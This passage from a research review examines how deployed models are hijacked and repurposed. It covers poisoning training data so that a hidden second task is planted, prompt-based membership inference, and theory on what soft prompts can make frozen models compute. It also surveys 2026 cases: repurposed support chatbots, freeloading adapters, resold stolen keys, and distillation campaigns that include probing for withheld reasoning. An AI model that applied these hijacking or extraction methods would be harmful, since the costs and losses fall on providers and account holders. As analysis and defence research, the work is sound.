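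Even there, the attacker faces a trade-off. When Si and colleagues strengthened the hidden signal, accuracy on film reviews rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent, but the translations' overlap with Google Translate's versions fell from 28.3 to 14.9. An operator who also ran a second translator might notice the decline.

### Who could supply the data

The obstacle for the attacker is getting enough planted examples into the training set. Salem and colleagues needed planted images to make up 17 per cent of the set to hide a digit-reading task, and about 44 per cent for their best result with faces. An outsider could hardly arrange that, but a contributor to a jointly trained model or a company that sells training data might.

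The text attack needed much less planted data. Si and colleagues give the share as 0.0139 per cent, but their counts of 63,450 planted examples and about 4.5 million genuine ones put it at 1.4 per cent. With a tenth as many planted examples, the model performed the hidden task barely better than guessing. Si and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish the material online and wait for a developer to collect it, but they tested only models they trained themselves.

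*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of planted images to 50 per class by hiding the second task in a condensed dataset, a small artificial collection meant to replace a large one. The hijacked networks exceeded 96 per cent accuracy on hidden tasks with ten classes and 64 per cent on those with a hundred. But the victim has to train mainly on the attacker's collection, and accuracy on the hidden task fell sharply once genuine data made up more than 70 per cent of the total. Several hijacked networks also did poorly at their intended task, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs with only 64 to 68 per cent accuracy, compared with about 90 per cent for the clean network Salem and colleagues trained on the full dataset. This low accuracy gives victims a strong reason to add real data, which weakens the attack.

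Evidence from larger models is limited. Si and colleagues found that a larger version of their translation model performed the hidden task better, scoring 92.2 per cent compared with 84.6 for the smaller one, so size may help the attacker. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examines instruction-tuned language models, the kind used in chatbots, and assumes an attacker who can only add training examples. This attacker plants biased content in the model's answers to one type of request, rather than a separate task. None of these studies hid a second task in a current general-purpose chatbot.

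### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Reprogramming can also help with membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record, such as a patient's file or a copyrighted article, was in a model's training set. Models tend to be slightly more confident about text they were trained on than about other text, and Huang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ReproMIA*, trained a soft prompt to widen that difference.

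For each token in the record, they compute

z = (log p − μ) / σ,

where p is the probability the model gave to that token, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at that point. They then average z over the tokens where it is lowest, because a model that has memorised a passage is unusually confident even about its surprising words. Training adjusts the soft prompt until known members score higher than known non-members. To test a new record, the user places the soft prompt in front of it and checks whether the score passes a threshold.

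WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, labels passages from before a model's training cutoff as members of its training data and later ones as non-members. A randomly chosen member outscored a randomly chosen non-member 92 to 94 per cent of the time, averaged over six models with up to 66 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But because the labels depend on date, a prompt trained on these examples could learn to tell old text from new without detecting memory.

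MIMIR, a benchmark that draws both groups from the same sources, removes most of that shortcut, and most of the success disappears. Outside computer code, the figure was between 49 and 58 per cent on models with up to 12 billion parameters. On code, it reached 74 per cent with the largest model, but simpler methods without a learned prompt did slightly better.

An output monitor would have little to detect, since the model returns only probabilities and the user keeps the threshold. The method's main weakness is the access it requires. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only send queries and read scores, but their method for language models needs an interface that accepts learned vectors and returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A text-only chat service does not accept such vectors or return those probabilities. The attacker also needs a set of records whose membership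 is already known. The method therefore suits an auditor working with the developer's cooperation much better than an outsider.

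## Mathematical results on what a frozen model can be made to do

Unlike an experiment, which can show that one program works on one model, a proof can cover every possible program, including those nobody has tried. But proofs usually apply only to models much simpler than the ones companies deploy, so the assumptions behind each theorem matter as much as its conclusion.

### Linear models and a single ReLU unit

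Suppose a model receives one number x from the user's data and one number θ from the program. A linear model might return x + θ. A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, computes the same sum but returns zero if the sum is negative.

| Program θ | Linear, x = 1 | Linear, x = −1 | ReLU, x = 1 | ReLU, x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

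The linear model's output is always 2 higher for x = 1 than for x = −1, so no program can make x = −1 score higher than x = 1. With the ReLU unit, the gap is 1, 2 and 0 for the three programs in turn, because the program now affects how strongly the unit responds to the data. Setting θ = −2 switches the unit off.

One ReLU unit still cannot reverse the order of the two inputs, but two can. Take the sum

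ReLU(x + θ₁) + ReLU(−x + θ₂).

With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = −2, the network outputs 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. With θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0, it outputs 0 for x = 1 and 1 for x = −1. The weights are the same in both cases, and changing θ₁ and θ₂ only changes which unit is silenced.

A program can repurpose a linear model in a very limited way by moving its threshold. A model that detects temperatures above 0 degrees will detect temperatures above 30 if the program first subtracts 30 from every reading. But moving the threshold can produce only 11 of the 1,024 ways to sort ten different readings into two groups.

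### Random networks

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that silencing the right units is enough to reprogram a large network that nobody has trained. Their network has two layers and computes

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x).

Each of the network's k neurons has a list wⱼ of d random weights, one for each input value, and a random output weight aⱼ of either 1/√k or −1/√k.

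The new task is to distinguish two classes of black-and-white images. Each class has a pattern of d pixels, and the two patterns are negatives of each other. Each image is a noisy copy of its class's pattern, in which each pixel has flipped with probability ½ − τ. When τ is 0.05, a pixel matches the pattern 55 per cent of the time.

For a pattern φ, a neuron is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ·φ) is positive, because it then tends to push the output towards the correct class. It is unhelpful if that product is negative. The program does not change the helpful neurons, but subtracts √(d/u) from the sum inside each unhelpful one, where u is the number of unhelpful neurons. This makes the unhelpful neurons contribute less, much as θ = −2 did in the small example.

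To do this, the program p has to shift each neuron by its own chosen amount. The shift at neuron j is wⱼ·p, so finding p means solving k equations in d unknowns. If the network is no wider than its input (k ≤ d) and its weights are random, the equations have a solution with probability 1. As d grows, the expected accuracy approaches 100 per cent, provided 1/τ grows more slowly than √k and the length of the data vectors grows more slowly than d/√k.

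The theorem is weak evidence that someone could steal useful computation this way, because the user needs φ to construct the program, and anyone who knows φ can classify the images by counting matching pixels. With 10,000 pixels and τ = 0.05, an image matches its own class's pattern in about 5,500 pixels, give or take 50, so a count above 5,000 almost always identifies the class. When the network is much narrower than its input, the program is also conspicuous, with values typically about as large as those of an image whose pixels are all 1 or −1.

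### Training that makes reprogramming fail

The same paper describes a kind of training that removes this flexibility. The training data must have two classes, and the dot product of two examples must be positive if they belong to the same class and zero or negative otherwise. Englert and Lazić proved that if training takes infinitely small steps and never stops, each neuron either fades away or settles into one of two directions, v₊ for the positive class and v₋ for the negative one. Up to scale, the network then computes

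ReLU(v₊·x) − ReLU(v₋·x).

This can be positive only if v₊·x is larger than v₋·x, and negative only if it is smaller. Any decision the network makes is therefore the one a linear model with weights v₊ − v₋ would make, and the program can again only move a threshold.

If c is the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v₋ and the new task's pattern, and c is negative, no program can achieve an accuracy above

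½ + ½ exp(−2dτ²c²).

With 10,000 pixels, τ = 0.05 and c = −0.5, this is less than 50.001 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the user fixed the output mapping in advance. Someone who swapped the two labels could succeed here, because the new pattern is close to the reverse of the old task's direction. Swapping would hardly help with an unrelated pattern, for which c is typically around 0.01. A linear model with those weights would classify only about 54 per cent of examples correctly even with the better mapping.

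This result doesn't give operators a practical defence, because few real datasets meet its condition and real training runs are finite. Networks trained on ImageNet for an ordinary length of time are easy to reprogram. Englert and Lazić left the question of whether long training makes reprogramming fail in practice to later work.

### Experiments on untrained networks

Elsayed and colleagues had mostly failed to reprogram untrained networks and suspected that badly scaled weights were the cause. Englert and Lazić tested six image networks and found that scaling mattered a great deal. The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages and variances recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded values, and the default settings leave these layers with no effect. The researchers set the layers by passing one batch of 50 random-noise images through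 each network, then froze the whole network.

They also tried enlarging each handwritten digit to the full size of the input and blending it with the program, with the digit contributing about 4.6 per cent of the blend. Five of the six untrained networks then classified between 88.8 and 91.8 per cent of the test digits correctly, and the sixth, ResNet-152V2, classified 72.0 per cent correctly. The trained networks had scored between 95.0 and 97.5 per cent in 2018.

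The comparison is inexact because blending worked better and more reliably than the frame used in 2018. Even so, someone can reprogram an untrained network to read digits, so that task is a poor test of whether a user is exploiting anything a company paid to train.

### Gradient alignment as an explanation

Some trained networks are hard to reprogram even when the new task seems close to the old one. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) reprogrammed AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, to read Arabic digits. Despite considerable effort, they could not do the same with CWNet, a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits.

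Their explanation approximates the loss by a straight line. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on picture i with respect to the program. A small program δ then changes the average loss by about δ·g, where g is the average of all the gradients. If every value in the program must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is to set each one to 1 or −1, opposite in sign to the matching entry of g. This lowers the loss by

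|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|.

The reduction is greater when the program has more values to adjust and when the pictures' gradients agree. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement by

r = (sum of the sizes of the entries of g) / (average of the same sum over the individual gᵢ).

Two pictures with the same gradient, (2, −1), give r = 1. If the second gradient is (−2, 1), the average is zero and so is r, because any small change that helps one picture harms the other equally. Different gradients can also give r = 1. With (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for example, changing a different value helps each picture, and neither change harms the other.

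Zheng and colleagues report that both factors correlated with success across fourteen reprogramming tasks. Englert and Lazić object that r correlated significantly with accuracy only when it was measured on the network after reprogramming, not before. By then, the user has already trained the program and can test whether it works.

The linear approximation may be part of the problem, because it is accurate only for small changes or for models that respond almost linearly, and a program can fill most of an image with values of any size. An operator therefore can't use r to certify that a model is safe to deploy.

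### Which labels a program can reach

Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, analysed services that return only a single label. For such a service, the input change determines which original labels come back for the user's data, and the output mapping can only rename those labels. They proved that the error remaining even with unlimited training data, beyond the lowest error any method could achieve on the task, is exactly

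the minimum over input changes of (information lost in the labels + cost of a restricted mapping).

Suppose a user wants a model to read ten equally common digits, but every available input change makes it return either "shark" or "ostrich". The output mapping can translate each label into only one digit. If "shark" means 3 and "ostrich" means 7, the user can never get the other eight digits, so accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many examples the user has and however good the model is. If the digits could otherwise be read without error, the lost information lowers accuracy by at least 80 percentage points. If the mapping had to translate both labels as 3, accuracy could not exceed 10 per cent, and the restriction on the mapping would account for the further loss of 10 points.

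The limit applies when the user sends one query per picture. If the user sends the same digit with four different programs, the four two-way answers have 16 possible combinations. That would be enough to distinguish ten digits if suitable programs existed, though it would quadruple the traffic. The limit also does not apply to a service that returns scores, because two pictures with the same top label can have very different scores.

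Ye and colleagues tested their theory on two small networks trained to read upright digits. The new task was to tell whether a digit rotated 90 degrees was odd or even. The user could either leave the picture alone or choose one of four rotations. The user could also either assign odd and even freely to the ten labels or only split the labels at a single cut-off. The table shows the error on new digits after training with 3,200 examples.

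| Input change | Output mapping | Simple network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single cut-off | 43.9% | 39.6% |
| None | Any | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| Rotation | Single cut-off | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Rotation | Any | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Rotation, untrained network | Any | 43.6% | 50.8% |

The user needed both the rotation and the free mapping to reach the lowest error, and with both, 50 examples were enough. More data could not make up for a missing rotation or a restricted mapping.

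The last row need not conflict with the success of Englert and Lazić on untrained networks, because the programs were very different. A choice among four rotations can do little except turn the digit upright for a network that already recognises it. The blended programs had about 150,000 adjustable values for most of the networks, which gave training much more room to compensate for what the network lacked.

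Ye and colleagues also bounded how many labelled examples a user needs to come close to the best available program. For a program added to the input of a ReLU network, the number grows at most roughly as

(p(L + 1) + m) / ε²,

where p is the number of adjustable values in the program, L the number of hidden layers, m a measure of how flexible the output mapping is, and ε the extra error the user will accept. The frame around the squares in 2018 had about 264,000 values. Even leaving out the factor for layers, an ε of 5 percentage points would give more than 100 million examples. A frame of nearly the same size learned to classify handwritten digits from a training set of 60,000.

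The formula is therefore far too pessimistic to predict what an attacker needs, since it has to cover the worst possible task. For one specially constructed family of tasks, Ye and colleagues proved that no learning method can do substantially better. Their explicit formulas cover only linear models and basic ReLU networks, and transformers need a different analysis.

### Transformers that a prompt can turn into anything

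Several theorems, called universality results, show that a frozen transformer can imitate any function in a large class if it receives the right soft prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves one for Lipschitz functions, whose outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. For any chosen accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate every such function, with a different prompt for each.

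The researchers built the transformer for this purpose. They divided the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions from inputs to outputs, and gave each function its own prompt. The transformer contains all of these functions, and the prompt selects one. If each number is divided into ten steps, there are 10¹⁰ functions that take one number and return one, and 10²⁰⁰ that take two and return two.

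This proves that the transformer design can support such behaviour, but it is poor evidence about a model trained on text. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, criticise these constructions as artificial. They calculate that one construction would need a prompt whose size is a number with about 10⁶⁴⁰ digits to memorise just two short question-and-answer pairs.

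Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the weights do not need to be specially chosen. Their transformer has a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. They proved that, with probability 1, a soft prompt can make it approximate any sufficiently smooth function that returns one number, on a bounded region of inputs.

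The proof uses an old statistical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, it predicts the answer for a new input x by a weighted average,

Σᵢ Kᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²).

Examples close to x get more weight, and h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the answer is 2 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, and h is 0.5. For x = 0.25 the two weights are about 0.88 and 0.32, so the prediction is about 2.54.

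An attention layer also computes a weighted average, with exponential weights. Hsu and Lai therefore give each example its own vector in the soft prompt, chosen so that its attention weight matches Kᵢ and its contribution equals yᵢ. If the input has d numbers, each vector must satisfy d + 2 linear equations. For ten numbers, that is 12 equations, while a transformer's vectors can have thousands of adjustable entries, so a solution almost always exists even if the model's weights are random. A further constant in the equations makes the new input's own contribution to the average negligible.

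The prompt's length becomes a problem when the inputs vary in many independent ways. For functions that meet the Lipschitz condition, the average squared error falls roughly as

n^(−2/(2 + D)),

where D is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many prompt vectors when D is 1, and a million times as many when D is 10.

The theorem helps explain why a soft prompt could make an untrained transformer predict coin flips, a result that is hard to reconcile with the view that prompts only select among learned tasks. The construction is almost useless for stealing computation, though, because the user puts the answers to the examples into the prompt and the transformer only averages them, which the user could do with a few lines of code. The user also needs access to the weights, in order to solve the equations, and an interface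 that accepts vectors.

### What prompts cannot do

Wang and colleagues also proved a limit that seems to contradict the universality results. For a single-layer transformer that meets some technical conditions, they constructed two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it answer correctly.

At an example's last token, the attention layer mixes a contribution from the rest of the example with one from the prompt. The direction of the prompt's contribution depends only on the prompt and that token, so if two examples end in the same token, the direction is the same for both and only the prompt's share of the mixture can differ. If the two correct answers need contributions in incompatible directions, a longer prompt doesn't help. In tests on three such datasets, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while changing the model's weights brought it almost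 to zero.

Hsu and Lai avoid this obstacle because their input is a single token that differs between questions, so the attention weights on the prompt differ too. A deeper transformer may also avoid it, since after the first layer the activation at the shared token depends on the tokens before it. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem for deeper models, but it requires that every layer shrink differences between inputs and that the prompt's vectors stay within a fixed size.

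Meyer and colleagues proved limits that apply to transformers of any depth. The number of arbitrary question-and-answer pairs that a prompt can reliably make a transformer reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Once the number of pairs exceeds a ceiling that depends on the model's parameters and the maximum size of the vectors, the share of possible answer sets that any prompt can produce shrinks exponentially as pairs are added, however long the prompt is. These limits are consistent with the theorem on random transformers, which concerns smooth functions instead of arbitrary answers and uses vectors that grow as the approximation improves.

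Prompts made of real tokens are more limited than prompts made of free vectors. A vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows 2⁹⁰ six-token prompts but 2¹⁵⁰ ten-token answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, six-token prompts can produce at most one in 2⁶⁰ of those answers to a given question.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this counting argument and adds limits that come from how attention works. If an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's average effect on it fades. If the prompt is extremely long compared with the question and answer, it takes nearly all the attention, so the model becomes almost equally likely to give a particular answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least on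 some transformers.

These theorems concern prompt lengths that grow without limit, and the length at which the effects begin depends on the model, so they don't imply that a particular chatbot will ignore a question after a prompt of 10,000 words. They also assume someone wants the model to produce arbitrary answers, but a person repurposing a chatbot usually wants answers it could already give under some other instruction.

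### Existence, search and access

A suitable program may exist even though nobody can find it, and one that is easy to compute from the weights may be impossible to find through queries. A single ReLU unit can illustrate the difference. Let its output be

ReLU(x + c·θ − 99),

where c is a fixed list of 100 weights, each either 1 or −1, and the program θ is another list of the same kind. If θ matches c exactly, c·θ is 100, and the unit returns 2 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. A single mismatch lowers c·θ to 98, and both outputs are zero. Someone with full access can copy c from the weights and have a working program at once. Someone who can only send queries sees nothing but zeros until they guess all 100 values, and each guess has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being right.

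The theorems on random networks and random transformers establish that a program exists and give a way to compute it, but the computation uses the weights. In the learnability theorem, Ye and colleagues assume that the user has already found a program that makes close to the fewest possible errors on the training examples, and they give no method for finding one.

Finding a prompt that produces the desired answers can be hard even with full access to the model. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a prompt of real tokens can achieve a given loss is NP-complete, when the prompt may be at most polynomially longer than the answers. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The result holds even for a single question and answer. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in the weights of a transformer, so that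 finding the prompt means solving the puzzle.

An operator can't rely on this result for protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and the best possible prompt. A user needs only a prompt that works well enough on one model, and search programs often find one.

None of these theorems bounds how many queries an outsider must send to a deployed service. The number of labelled examples doesn't settle this, because a user may send each example thousands of times with slightly different programs. Experimental results have varied widely. About $20 of queries was enough to repurpose one commercial image service, but on LLaVA, query-based searches failed where gradient-based ones succeeded. The most useful theorem for an operator would give the minimum number of queries needed for a given task, depending on whether the service returns one label, a few scores or the full list.

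## Observed misuse of deployed chatbots and model services

People who repurpose a chatbot outside the laboratory usually ask for what they want in plain words. Reports from 2026 describe customer-service bots that answered programming questions, software that turned free chat websites into back ends for other programs, stolen and resold accounts, and companies that collected answers from a rival's model in bulk. The model did a new task in some of these cases, and in the rest it did its usual work for someone who had no right to use it.

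### Chipotle's ordering assistant

Pepper is a chatbot that takes orders for Chipotle, an American restaurant chain. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers found in March 2026 that it would also answer complex programming questions and write code. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window communicated with the company's servers and built an adapter that let other software send requests to Pepper. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, and published the combination as ChipotlAI Max. Anyone who installed it could generate code at Chipotle's expense.

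The adapter implemented both outer functions in the composition formula. It turned a programming request into a customer's chat message (g) and the reply into a form the coding tool could read (h). Neither step required training, because Pepper accepted requests in English.

The developers announced this repurposing themselves, so nobody had to detect it. The early examples spread on social media, and ChipotlAI Max soon had 824 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to block the adapter, but does not specify the change. Chipotle had not sued, and lawyers told Gizmodo that a hacking charge was unlikely.

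CIO, a trade publication for technology managers, reports that Chipotle says the viral post was Photoshopped and that Pepper has no generative AI and cannot write code. If so, Pepper could not have served as a coding back end. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also describes the adapter as real, though neither Vercel nor Gizmodo mentions testing it. The reported changes suggest that there was something to fix, and CX Foundation (2026) wrote as early as 24 March that Chipotle had tightened its bot. It is unknown how well Pepper wrote code or how many people used it for that.

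### Other chatbots with a narrow job

The evidence about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, is firmer. A post on 6 March 2026 recommended it as a free way to use Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Tom's Hardware reports that in the post, Rufus received a complex modelling question unrelated to shopping. CIO reproduced this kind of misuse. CX Foundation noted later that month that Amazon, unlike Chipotle, had not tightened its bot's restrictions.

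Two famous examples do not show how many chatbots are open to such use. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, in *Wild Chatbots*, searched web data from July 2024 and found 3,094 websites that used one of 20 ready-made chatbot plugins. Eight of the plugins, installed on more than 1,500 of those sites, had a flaw that lets an outsider push the bot into unrelated tasks. In an early test, the researchers exploited the flaw with 93 per cent success. They had not yet measured how often the bots would do such tasks without the flaw, but expected the rate to be close to zero. Rufus's behaviour suggests the rate could be much higher for some bots.

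Vercel published traffic figures for an incident on its own service, which is unusual. On 12 April 2026, requests to its documentation chatbot rose to about ten times their normal volume, peaking at 1,300 a minute. Vercel calculated that the model would have cost more than $10,000 a day at that rate, or about half a cent per request. The requests came through residential internet connections that hid their true origin, so limits on traffic per address were useless.

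Vercel does not report what the senders asked for. They may have wanted code, or text to resell, and many requests may have been about the documentation. The incident therefore shows large-scale automated use, but not necessarily use for a new task. Vercel also sells the bot-detection product that it credits with ending the attack.

### Counting projects that repackage free access

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a broader practice in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*. They define freeloading as taking the free access a company offers to a language model through its own website or app and repackaging it as an API, an interface that other programs can call. The definition excludes paid subscriptions and official developer interfaces.

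The researchers first examined 100 projects by hand and found that 76 qualified. They used the common features of these 76 to design a larger search of GitHub, in which an AI coding agent traced where each program sent its requests. Two of the three tests concerned the code, and the last required checking the provider's prices and documentation.

| Stage of the search | Projects remaining |
|---|---|
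| Distinct results from 24 search queries | 5,181 |
| Contains more than a list of links or a tutorial | 5,032 |
| Offers an API for language-model requests | 1,216 |
| Sends those requests to a model and returns its answers | 767 |
| Draws on a free allowance meant for a website or app | 510 |
| Confirmed by hand | 507 |

Adding the original 76 and removing duplicates gave 513 projects. The researchers checked 100 of the rejected projects and found two that met the definition. If that rate held for the roughly 4,500 projects rejected at these stages, the search missed about 90.

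The 513 projects contain 1,588 inference paths, which are separate routes through the code from an incoming request to a company's model and back. The paths lead to 64 services. Just over half of the projects use at least one of the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT chat websites. Most projects (404) use a service with a free tier, 209 use one with a free trial, and 49 use one that offers promotional credits, with some overlap. On 304 paths (19.1 per cent), the software selects or rotates accounts, so someone with several accounts can use the free allowance of each.

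Of the 513 projects, 93.0 per cent date from 2026. The number of new projects rose from 41 in July to 91 in September, then fell to 84 in October. These figures probably overstate the growth, because a snapshot taken in November 2026 misses older projects that their owners had deleted. Copying also adds to the count, since 90 of the projects share part of their development history with at least one other.

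Most of the 64 services are general chat assistants or coding tools. A program that sends questions to ChatGPT by an unofficial route doesn't give the model a new task, even though nearly all the providers' terms forbid some part of the arrangement. Pepper, also on the list, is an exception because its task does change. Freeloading on this scale is therefore good evidence that people want model access without paying for it, but much weaker evidence of repurposing.

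### What published code leaves out

Source code shows what a program would do if someone ran it with suitable settings, but not whether anyone runs it, how many requests they send, or whether the provider has since blocked them. For example, an account-rotation feature has no effect until someone loads several accounts into it. Pepper's place on the list also doesn't settle Chipotle's dispute with the press, because the code sends requests to Pepper and returns the replies regardless of their quality.

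The number of stars a project has is only a rough guide to how much it is used. The median project had one star, while the ten most popular had 89.0 per cent of all the stars and the top project had 75,841. Giving a star takes little effort, and people may do it because a project amuses them, as many probably did with ChipotlAI Max. Hou and colleagues also followed 199 projects for three months after the month of their creation, and 110 received no further changes, either because their owners had abandoned them or possibly because the programs already worked.

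In April 2026 the maintainer of one DeepSeek adapter complained that people were registering accounts in bulk and using the software to relay requests for others. Anyone making money this way has a reason to keep improvements private. Public code could therefore understate organised freeloading while overstating the casual kind, and only the providers can count the actual requests.

### Stolen and resold access

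Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes intermediaries called "transfer stations" that sell access to leading models at a fraction of the official price. Many use stolen keys, which are strings of characters that identify the customer to bill, so anyone who holds a key can spend that customer's money. In some cases Unit 42 handled, attackers had connected exposed keys to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them.

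Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that resellers offer access at discounts of 70 to 90 per cent. Kirk's team at Okta, a login security company, examined data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers. The data included thousands of still-valid login sessions at technology and AI companies, and dozens of working keys. Other resellers pool the free credits from fake sign-ups rather than stealing from individual customers. One of them, Poison Claude, accidentally exposed its records, which showed nearly 900 active users.

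Both companies sell protection against these crimes, so they tend to publish striking cases. Neither estimates the size of the market. Hou and colleagues cite a broader figure from the payments company Stripe, which suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4 per cent of customer sign-ups at the AI companies it analysed.

A stolen API key doesn't change what the model does, but it leaves the account holder with the bill. A monitor that looked for unusual tasks would therefore miss the theft, whereas a spending limit might stop it within an hour. A repurposed support bot presents the opposite problem, because anyone may open the chat window, but the operator never offered the bot for writing software.

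Vercel warns that attackers wrap a company's chatbot in an adapter like Pepper's and resell its answers. They could profit even at 5 to 10 per cent of the list price because they pay nothing for the model. Vercel's own incident may have been an example, but Vercel doesn't say that it traced any sales.

### Collecting answers to train rival models

Some customers want a model's answers so they can train their own models on them. This is a standard technique called distillation. Companies openly distill their own models but usually forbid competitors from distilling them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

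Many of the requests would have looked innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might write. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Resellers made the pattern harder to see by mixing this traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

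By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
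| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, which is a lot for a person but plausible for an automated coding tool. Xiaomi's requests came from more than 1,500 accounts and averaged about 13 a day per account. An operator examining those accounts one at a time would have had little reason to suspect them.

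Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. As with the Chipotle adapter, the model was the hidden back end of another product, but here the users also didn't know which model was answering them.

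The September report describes a fraud that was hard to detect from any single conversation. An app studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and in two weeks the characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service. According to Anthropic, no individual exchange showed the deception or the charges to users, although in a few cases the model's reasoning identified the harm.

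Anthropic has a strong interest in how people see the distillation campaigns. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued in its February announcement that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Fudan University (2026) stresses this connection in a memo on the dispute. China's commerce ministry says the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports. Each attribution rests largely on account and network records that outsiders cannot inspect.

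The counts are hard to check for the same reason. Lawfare describes an earlier letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba's operators had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. To reach 151 million by the end of July, they would have had to average more than 2 million a day for the following eight weeks, not far below the reported peak. They may have done so, or Anthropic may have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter.

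In February, Google and OpenAI reported campaigns similar to those Anthropic described, according to Lawfare. The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name six companies and describe traffic that the senders deliberately spread over several providers so that no single provider would see all of it. The US government has its own stake in the rivalry with China, but its support makes the accusations harder to dismiss as one company's lobbying. It seems likely that large-scale collection took place, but the exact totals and who was responsible for each campaign are less certain.

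Whether this counts as repurposing depends on whether one considers only Claude's answers or also how the customer used them. Claude answered the kind of questions it was built to answer, and the customer then did what was forbidden by training another model on the replies. An operator faces much the same difficulty as with the "ostrich" label, because in both cases the user does the forbidden part where the operator can't see it.

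### Learned inputs and plain requests

None of these reports describes anyone using a learned program, a soft prompt or activation steering against a live service. Hou and colleagues sorted what they found in the 1,588 paths into 30 mechanisms, which include none of these three methods. Tsai and colleagues and, later, Zhang and colleagues trained programs against commercial services, but in their own experiments.

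None of these investigations reports misuse of narrow image classifiers, the commercial services that researchers have found easiest to reprogram. This is only weak evidence that nobody misuses them. Hou and colleagues searched for code that advertises free access to chatbots, so their search would not have found a program for an image classifier. Anthropic selected notable cases from the activity it had detected. Someone who had covertly repurposed a classifier would gain nothing by disclosing it, and an operator who checked only the labels would find nothing to report.

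Lack of need probably explains the absence of observed cases involving learned inputs better than perfect concealment does. In the satellite-photograph tests, learned inputs cost several times as much as asking GPT-4o directly and were hardly more accurate. Someone who wants code from a support bot can ask for it in one sentence and see at once whether the request worked. Learned inputs make more sense for a classifier that takes no instructions or a model that refuses them.

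The closest case to an optimised attack in the 2026 reports is a test by one of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for exposing reasoning that Anthropic tries to withhold. Most failed, and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This trial-and-error search on a live service resembles a query-based attack without the gradient estimates. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, as Elsayed and colleagues added the same border to every picture. But in both Alibaba's case and the laboratory's test, the result was text that a person could read.

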